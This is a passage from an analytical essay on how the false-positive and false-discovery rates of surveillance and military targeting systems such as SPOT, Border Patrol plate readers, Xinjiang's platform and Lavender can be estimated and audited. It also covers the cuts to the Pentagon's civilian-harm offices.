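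Homeland Security rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding for SPOT and called its statistical analysis misleading. GAO answered that it had repeated the department's calculations and then extended them to all the referrals, which linked 18 of 41 behavioural signs to high-risk outcomes, compared with 14 in the original study. The calculations used a database that GAO considered unreliable, partly because officers could enter only eight behaviours for each passenger. GAO concluded that the data couldn't show whether the signs worked. TSA later cut the list to 36 signs, and GAO found no valid evidence for most of those, according to The Fiscal Times' *TSA Agents Ferreting Out Terrorists May Be Flying Blind*.

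A properly run random sample would have shown how often ordinary passengers carry forged papers or drugs, but it would have provided almost no information about attackers. If one passenger in a million were planning an attack, a sample of 71,589 would have only about a 7% chance of including at least one.

### Suspicious journeys by car

*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a US programme much closer to the military ones. The Associated Press investigation, published that November, drew on interviews with eight former officials, court files, police reports and messages between officers. Border Patrol cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, read number plates across the country, and software flags vehicles by where they came from, where they were going and which route they took. The agency uses the term "patterns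 of life" and looks for "abnormal" ones. Driving on back roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region can count as suspicious.

In 2022, Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the border and went to a business meeting with a colleague. Sheriff's deputies stopped him on the way back at the Border Patrol's request, held him for more than an hour and found nothing in his car. One deputy said, "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens."

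In February 2025, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving parcels from families in South Carolina towards Mexico when a police officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. The officer arrested him even though he could answer questions and had agreed to a search, which found no contraband. His employer explained that customers usually paid in cash. Prosecutors never brought charges, but clearing the driver's name and recovering the trailer cost the employer about $20,000.

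Estimates of the software's accuracy vary widely. A former agent in California said that searches found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious, which would mean a false discovery share of 15%. The deputy's remark suggests a share nearer 90%. A former official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. All three could be right, because the agent may have been describing hand-picked stops on a smuggling route, while the deputy may have meant all his searches. Nobody has published the number of drivers flagged, stopped or searched.

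That number is hard to reconstruct because of how the stops work. Officers call them "whisper stops" because the police give a traffic offence as the reason and conceal the federal tip. If they find nothing, the record may show only a warning for speeding, with no sign that an algorithm was wrong. Successes can also go uncounted, since former officials said the agency had offered to drop charges rather than reveal how it used its hidden cameras.

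Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, replied that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework". It declined to give operational details, citing national security. Four days after the investigation appeared, Senator Markey's office challenged the programme and its use of pretexts for stops in a letter. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program*, reported that other Democrats also doubted the programme was constitutional. They noted that courts have generally allowed police to record number plates on public roads but have restricted warrantless tracking by GPS or phone.

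The programme does not seem to have shrunk since then. In March 2026, The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* reported that residents of southern California had noticed new plate readers that appeared to belong to the Border Patrol. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* then reported that special units were also searching financial data and passing names to local police.

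One of those names was Kyle William Olson, whom police stopped in Montana in May 2026, officially for an obstructed number plate. An analyst had reported financial patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*. Officers tested Olson's blood and charged him with driving under the influence, and the authorities later charged him with intending to sell marijuana found in his vehicle. If that charge is sound, the analyst flagged him correctly. But the analyst had also looked at Olson's criminal history, so the case doesn't show how much the financial data added. The agency still won't explain how it obtained such records, according to EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, a privacy group's October 2026 analysis.

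### A list of detainees in Xinjiang

Chinese police in Xinjiang have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to collect data on residents and flag those it treats as potential threats. Most of the people it affects are Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used with the platform, had specialists reverse-engineer it, and published the results in 2019.

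The app told officials to watch for people who rarely socialised with their neighbours, often avoided the front door or used an unusual amount of electricity. It also treated people as suspicious if they stopped using a smartphone, drove someone else's car or had WhatsApp installed. All of these acts were lawful, and several would be unusual but harmless almost anywhere. For example, a household might use more electricity because a grandmother has moved in.

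The code showed what could trigger a flag, but not what happened to the people flagged. In 2020 Human Rights Watch published its analysis of a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Xinjiang's Aksu prefecture, with the reasons for their detention. One woman was listed for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when researchers rang it.

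Human Rights Watch concluded that the vast majority of people on the list whom the platform had flagged were detained for everyday, lawful behaviour. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for only about one detainee in ten. Even if all those accusations were true, about 90% of the people on the list were detained for something other than the threat the government says it is fighting.

That 90% isn't the platform's false discovery share, because the list omits everyone the platform flagged but officials released, and some detainees may have come to police attention in other ways. The authorities might not consider these detentions errors. If the system was meant to find people with relatives abroad or strong religious habits, it worked as intended, and the authorities would have detained more of them with a more accurate version.

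### What made counting possible

To count a screening system's errors, someone outside the agency must be able to see how many people it screened and what happened to those it flagged.

| System | Number screened | Follow-up of those flagged | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German passenger data | Known | Every match checked; no outcomes for objects | Questions in parliament |
| SPOT | Estimated | Recorded as far as arrest | Auditors with access to the data |
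| Border Patrol | Unknown | Individual cases only | A lawsuit, public records and former officials |
| Xinjiang platform | Unknown | A list of detainees only | A copy of the app and a leak |

Germany released its totals without naming passengers or describing the patterns its software looks for, but it classified the list of airlines connected to the system, saying this could reveal what its security agencies can do. A government can therefore publish error counts while keeping its methods secret, and Germany could add the missing number of confirmed pattern matches in the same way.

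As in the NSA courier case, none of the four records shows how many people the system missed, such as a smuggler who takes the main road at an ordinary hour.

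## Can the false-positive rate of a targeting system be audited?

German police can count false matches because an officer eventually meets the passenger. An army that uses a targeting system starts with much less. In the invented district of 1,000 people, it would know how many people its software had scored and how many it had flagged, but nothing else in this table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
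|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 16 (unknown) | 4 (unknown) | 20 (unknown) |
| Civilians | 49 (unknown) | 931 (unknown) | 980 (unknown) |
| Total | 65 (known) | 935 (known) | 1,000 (known) |

If investigators correctly established who all 65 flagged people were, they could fill in the first column and calculate the precision, 25%. The second column would stay blank, because agencies rarely investigate people the software did not flag.

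Without the second column, nobody can calculate the detection rate, but the false-positive rate barely depends on that column. Suppose the 935 unflagged people included 50 members of the group instead of 4. The detection rate would fall from 80% to 24%, while the false-positive rate would rise only from 5% to 5.2% (49 out of 934). When members are rare, auditors can treat nearly the whole population as civilians. But somebody still has to find out which of the flagged people are innocent to arrive at the 49.

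Once an army kills a flagged man, it can't question him and he can't contest its record of him. Unless somebody else investigates, that record is final, even though the army that keeps it also chose the target.

### One list, many error rates

A formula links the share of people flagged, which an army knows, to the rates it doesn't know:

flagged share = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

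Lavender reportedly marked up to 37,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, a flagged share of 1.6%. Suppose that 2% of residents, or 46,000 people, really were militants, which is close to the number in the later Israeli database. Each row below then produces a list of exactly 37,000 names:

| Militants on the list | Civilians on the list | Precision | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
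| 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% | 72% | 0.16% |
| 18,500 | 18,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.82% |
| 3,700 | 33,300 | 10% | 8% | 1.5% |

The formula has three unknowns and one known quantity, so even an exact count of flagged people is consistent with every row of the table. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

A low false-positive rate is also very weak evidence here that the list is accurate. Even if all 37,000 people on the list were civilians, the rate would be only 1.6%. An army could therefore truthfully announce a false-positive rate below 2% without checking anyone.

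Auditors need outside information to solve the formula. Membership lists captured from the armed group could help them estimate the base rate. Known members whose membership analysts hide from the software, as the NSA did with its couriers, could help them estimate the detection rate. Checking a sample of the flagged people, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender, is more direct.

### The 90% check

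Abraham says the check used a random sample of "several hundred" names, but doesn't give the exact size. Suppose it was 300 and the checkers found 30 wrong. The 95% interval for the share of wrong names on the whole list would be about 7% to 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 people in 37,000. (If the army repeated the check many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true share.) With 90 wrong names out of 900, the interval would be about 8% to 12%. Random sampling was the right method and a few hundred names is a respectable number, so the check's main weaknesses are not in its sampling.

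The 10% is a false discovery share, meaning the share of marked people who were marked in error. The false-positive rate is the share of civilians marked in error, and 3,700 errors among about 2.3 million residents put it below 0.2%. That rate overstates the software's accuracy, because the population includes children and women, whom it was not looking for. Roughly a quarter of Gaza's residents are adult men. If all 3,700 people marked in error were adult men, about 0.7% of Gaza's civilian men were on the list by mistake, about four times the rate for all civilians.

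It is also unclear what counted as correct. Abraham reports in one place that the check measured affiliation with Hamas, which could include ministry clerks, but elsewhere he describes the remaining 10% as people who did not belong to its military wing. One of his sources asked whether someone who helps Hamas without drawing a salary, or who used to be a member, is a Hamas operative. Two careful checkers could answer differently, which would change the error rate.

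Finally, the interval assumes that the checkers were always right. They were intelligence staff, who presumably relied on the army's own files. Those files may have contained the same calls and contacts that had raised the person's score. Suppose the checkers never rejected a real militant but wrongly confirmed some of the civilians. To find the true share of civilians on the list, divide the 10% they rejected by the share of civilians they recognised:

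| Civilians whom checkers recognised | True share of civilians on the list | Civilians among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 3,700 |
| Half | 20% | 7,400 |
| A quarter | 40% | 14,800 |

Nobody outside the army knows which row is closest to the truth. Checkers may also have made the opposite mistake, rejecting real militants because their files contained little information. A larger sample would narrow the interval around 10%, but it would not correct either kind of mistake.

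### Labels for the dead

After a strike, the record of who was a militant can be less reliable than a checker's guess, because it may rest on an assumption. The Obama administration reportedly counted military-age men in a strike zone as militants by default. When ProPublica asked about this, an anonymous official confirmed a narrower version of the practice. He said that if fighting-age men were in a house where the government knew people were making explosives or plotting an attack, it assumed that all of them were involved. ProPublica couldn't establish whether the practice was new, or whether it applied only to the CIA's strikes.

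The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied in its summary of strikes outside war zones (ODNI, 2016) that the government considered all military-aged males near a target to be combatants. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that military doctrine doesn't define "military-aged male", and that in parts of Afghanistan "fighting-age" covered anyone from 15 to 70.

Some officials distrusted the counting at the time. One complained to The New York Times, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are" (quoted in The Intercept, 2014). In June 2011 John Brennan said there had been no collateral deaths for nearly a year. That period includes the strike on the tribal council at Datta Khel, so an auditor who relied on the official labels would have counted no false positives in that strike.

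Outsiders can't use published totals to correct mistaken combatant labels. The US government's 2016 summary counted between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants killed in 473 strikes but, as the American Society of International Law notes, didn't give the date or place of any strike.

Leaked documents show how the military labelled the people it killed in Operation Haymaker, a hunt for individual members of the Taliban and Al-Qaeda in north-eastern Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013. According to The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, 27 airstrikes over five months killed 155 people whom the military recorded as EKIA, "enemy killed in action". The strikes hit 19 of their intended targets, known as "jackpots". The documents list a 70% success rate for the airstrikes, which is 19 jackpots divided by 27 missions, so the other deaths don't affect it.

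It isn't clear whether the 155 includes the 19. If it does, as The Intercept assumes in a glossary, 136 people died who were not the intended target. Many of them may have been fighters, since men near a Taliban commander often are. But the intelligence source who leaked the documents said that the military labelled a dead man EKIA unless evidence showed that he wasn't of military age or wasn't an enemy fighter. If the source is right, the records can't show how many of the 136 were civilians.

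In November 2012 a drone killed a man whom analysts had linked to signals from Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. The military's summary counted him as an enemy killed while confirmation that he was Munib was still pending. The request for the strike had included a confidence rating between nine and ten on a scale of one to ten. If the military kept such ratings together with properly investigated outcomes, auditors could check whether strikes rated nine out of ten hit the right person nine times in ten.

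Officials can also keep calling someone a militant after learning that he was not the intended target. On 3 May 2023 a US drone in Syria killed Lotfi Hassan Misto, a 56-year-old farmer, and the Pentagon announced that it had killed a senior al-Qaeda figure. After reporters questioned this, one official said the military was no longer confident of its claim. Another said that Misto was not the original target but that "we believe the person to be al-Qaeda". Just Security's *Death by Drones* points out that the evidence was classified and that a rival of al-Qaeda controlled the area. Central Command concluded a year later that Misto was a civilian.

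If an army trains targeting software on its own strike records, a farmer wrongly recorded as an enemy will raise the scores of people who live as he did. Auditors who test the software against the same records will count such errors as correct identifications.

### Proving a very low rate

Auditors can avoid many of these problems by testing the software on people they already know to be civilians, but they may need many such people. If a system wrongly flags a share *f* of civilians, the chance that it flags none of *n* civilians is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *f*. By what statisticians call the "rule of three", if a test on *n* civilians produces no false flags, the auditors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*.

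For the invented district, auditors could show that the false-positive rate is below 5% with only 60 confirmed civilians, if the system flagged none of them. To show that it is below 0.008%, the figure in the NSA courier slides that The Intercept published, they would need about 37,500 confirmed civilians with no false flags, or about 59,000 with one.

Even a system that meets the standard would usually fail this test. If its true rate were 0.004%, half the limit, it would wrongly flag at least one of the 37,500 people about 78% of the time. The auditors would need to test a larger group and allow for a few false flags.

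The civilians in the test also have to resemble the people the system will score. Teachers and hospital staff are fairly easy to confirm as civilians because employers can vouch for them, but testing the system on them gives little evidence of how often it would wrongly flag farmers or smugglers. Auditors could instead use phone records from a province where the armed group has no members, so that every flag would be false. This would be an easy way to catch a very bad system, but it couldn't establish the false-positive rate in a war zone, where people flee, share phones and lose power.

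### A workable audit

An audit of a targeting system would therefore have to combine several methods, none of them unusual. Together they could estimate the share of innocent people on a list to within a useful range, though probably not precisely.

The army would begin by freezing the version of the software under test, along with its threshold and its definition of a member. It would log every score, including those of people the software didn't flag, and later what each reviewer saw and decided, and how long the review took. Without such a log, a headquarters can find itself unable to say whether AI played a part in a particular strike, as Central Command did.

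The next stage is a trial in which the software scores people but nobody acts on the flags. Acting on them spoils the measurement, because a strike removes the person and extra surveillance produces more material on flagged people than on anyone else. The analysts who normally use the software shouldn't see the results either, or they will start looking for evidence against the flagged people.

Auditors then draw random samples of flagged and unflagged people. A few hundred names are enough for the flagged group. The unflagged group is harder to audit because so few people in it belong to the armed group. In the invented district, a random sample of 100 unflagged people would include none of the 4 missed members nearly two times in three. Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed members are more likely to be, and weighting the results to correct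 for it. If they investigate one in 20 people there and one in 1,000 elsewhere, each missed member they find near the threshold counts as 20 and each one they find elsewhere counts as 1,000.

Independent judges decide whether each person in the samples is a member or a civilian. They see flagged and unflagged people mixed together, without the scores, and rely as far as possible on evidence that the software didn't use, such as informants, captured documents or interviews. They must also be allowed to say they can't tell. If they examine 300 flagged people and find 200 members and 40 civilians, with 60 cases unresolved, the false discovery share is between 13% and 33%. An army would report 13% if it treated the unresolved cases as members, but 33% is the more natural figure under the presumption of civilian status.

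Auditors can also test the system on people known to be civilians. They should include some whom the software is likely to misclassify, such as journalists who interview militants, ambulance drivers and people who have recently fled. A separate false-positive rate for each group would show whether the system repeatedly flags the same few professions, which an overall average can hide. Auditors could also give reviewers these people's files to see how many the reviewers clear. They should do this only in a trial that has no connection to live operations, because a failed test could otherwise get someone killed.

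An audit's result holds only for the threshold, definition and population that the auditors tested. They would have to repeat at least part of the audit whenever any of these changed, and certainly after an evacuation order. Lavender's users reportedly changed both the threshold and the definition, sometimes because they had run out of targets, and nobody has reported a new check after each change.

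Once the army uses the system in attacks, people outside the chain of command need to investigate a random sample of the strikes. Investigations usually follow complaints or press reports, so they mostly cover strikes in places that reporters can reach. The strike that killed Zemari Ahmadi, for example, was in Kabul, a capital city full of journalists. A random sample would give a strike on a remote village the same chance of a proper investigation as one in Kabul.

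### Secrecy, privacy and speed

Armed forces have reason to worry that an audit would expose their methods, so auditors with security clearances could examine the records and publish only totals, much as the German government does for air passengers. Larry Lewis's research on US operations in Afghanistan is a military precedent. Much of the work he did as a contractor was classified, but he could still tell The Intercept that, in the period he examined, drone strikes there were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft. The detection rate is more sensitive, because fighters could use it to judge how likely they are to escape notice. An army could keep that rate secret and still publish the share of innocent people on its lists.

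Auditors can count a targeting system's mistakes without understanding how it makes them. Human Rights Watch describes the data behind Lavender's ratings as "technically impossible to scrutinize". That may be true of the reasons for a particular score, and it would matter to anyone trying to contest one.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. To learn what the software misses, auditors have to look closely at people whom nobody suspects, often in a population already under heavy surveillance. They can keep the samples small, use existing records where possible and delete the files afterwards. They can also promise not to pass anything on to the targeting staff, but I doubt they would keep that promise if they discovered a planned bombing.

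Lack of time is not a strong objection to an audit. The Israeli army reportedly checked its sample within about two weeks of the outbreak of war. It had used a similar tool in May 2021, so it had more than two years before the war to run a slower and better test. Thirty people could review 300 files in four weeks, even if two judges each spent a day on every file.

More worryingly, audits may make armies less careful. After the 90% result, the army reportedly stopped requiring officers to examine the evidence behind each name. One of Abraham's sources said that mistakes "were treated statistically", so an officer who wasn't sure about a particular person could rely on the average. Measuring the error rate in that case seems to have made things worse for the people in the other 10%. An audit can establish how reliable a flag is as evidence, but somebody still has to verify each target. Auditors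 should therefore measure the errors that remain after human review as well as those of the software, so that an army can't drop the review and still cite the good result.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

In the United States, the obvious candidates to run such an audit are the offices that the Pentagon set up under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan called for much of what an audit would need, including a shared database of incidents, common terms for levels of certainty and "red teams" to challenge mistaken identifications. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would provide training and analysis.

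The Defense Department's internal watchdog (DoD Inspector General, 2026) found that seven of the plan's eleven objectives were mostly complete by February 2025, and that the database was on track to open that October. But the department had not fully met any objective by the deadline at the end of September 2025. Even before the cuts, hiring was slow, and the committee in charge didn't assign responsibility for each task until December 2024, in the plan's final year. Then the Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors, and the committee stopped meeting.

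Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth regarded civilian-protection work as "woke" and a distraction from lethality, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The Army's acting secretary called it redundant. Commanders mostly disagreed. When offered three ways to shrink or abolish the programme, nine chose the mildest, which would still cut 65% of the staff, and two asked to keep all of it. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. That risk is a reason to doubt that protecting civilians gets in the way of fighting, because a strike on a misidentified person also fails to hit the intended target.

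The programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen. The Center shrank from 40 to nine, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Both outlets report that Central Command has one specialist left, though they disagree on whether it started with 16 or 10. Officials told The Intercept that the Center's remaining staff could not investigate the strike on the school in Minab. In May 2026, Admiral Cooper said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions in Iran.

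The Center has also been developing an AI assistant and a tool that works with Maven to give commanders a fuller picture of where civilians are. In an Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time for civilian assessments by 97%. One defence official said the Maven tool provided a "better layer of protection". If the tools are accurate, they could partly make up for the lost staff, but the reported result concerns only speed, which is of little use if an assessment misses a school.

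The Pentagon still counts some of the civilians it kills, and it acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Defense One attributes all 153 to that spring's air campaign in Yemen, for which Airwars recorded at least 224. The gap between official and independent counts was far larger for 2009 to 2015, so official investigations can evidently find many victims. But the 2025 total left out everyone killed in the boat strikes, which again shows how a definition can exclude deaths from the count. An official told The Intercept (2026) that the annual report was a "total whitewash".

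In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff. Officials told ProPublica that commanders supported the idea, in a report carried by Defense One in August. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. In September, allied governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians. The United States had helped to found the group but sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

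Even 70 people could not fully audit Maven alongside their other duties, but they could maintain the database and investigate a random sample of strikes if the Pentagon gave them access.

### Watchdogs, legislators and casualty recorders

Inspectors general can read classified files and don't belong to the units they examine. The Pentagon's inspector general can also still criticise the department openly. In the May 2026 report, the office warned that the Pentagon might not be complying with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires it to have. But inspectors general can only make recommendations, and the Pentagon's policy chief rejected the need for the recommended plan to ensure compliance with the law. The inspector general listed that recommendation as unresolved.

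The office's independence is also in some doubt. President Trump dismissed the previous Defense Department inspector general in January 2025 (Shane, 2025, *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*). That October, lawmakers from both parties feared that further changes would discourage whistleblowers and watchdogs (Newhouse, 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*).

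Congress has more power and has already used some of it. Just Security notes that statutes require both the Center and the civilian-harm policy, so the Pentagon couldn't abolish them on its own. In May 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the Center's statute. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* describes a House hearing at which Representative Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the Army secretary of breaking the law by defunding the work. ProPublica reported that ten Democratic lawmakers made a similar argument in a letter to Hegseth. Protests like these have kept the offices legally in existence but haven't restored their staff. Congress could do more by attaching conditions to funding for targeting software, such as a log of every recommendation and an independent test before use. After Minab, Human Rights Watch's *Iran*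 (2026) called for a hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants, including AI's role.

Casualty recorders can supply an independent account of who died, which is what military records most lack. Airwars spent months checking who was killed at Minab and established the names of 157 people, including 123 children and 26 school staff. The Associated Press, quoted in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026), contrasted this with the Pentagon's silence. Airwars can't do the same everywhere, because most strikes attract less attention than an attack on a school, and in some places nobody dares to talk to researchers.

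Recorders also can't see who was on a target list, so they can't calculate precision or a false-positive rate on their own. The military has the lists but often doesn't know who the dead were. A cleared auditor could compare the two sets of records, strike by strike, without showing Airwars the classified ones. At present, even getting recorders' evidence to the military is unreliable. When Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian deaths in Venezuela to US Southern Command in 2026, it learned that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the evidence to the Center, which had nine staff left.
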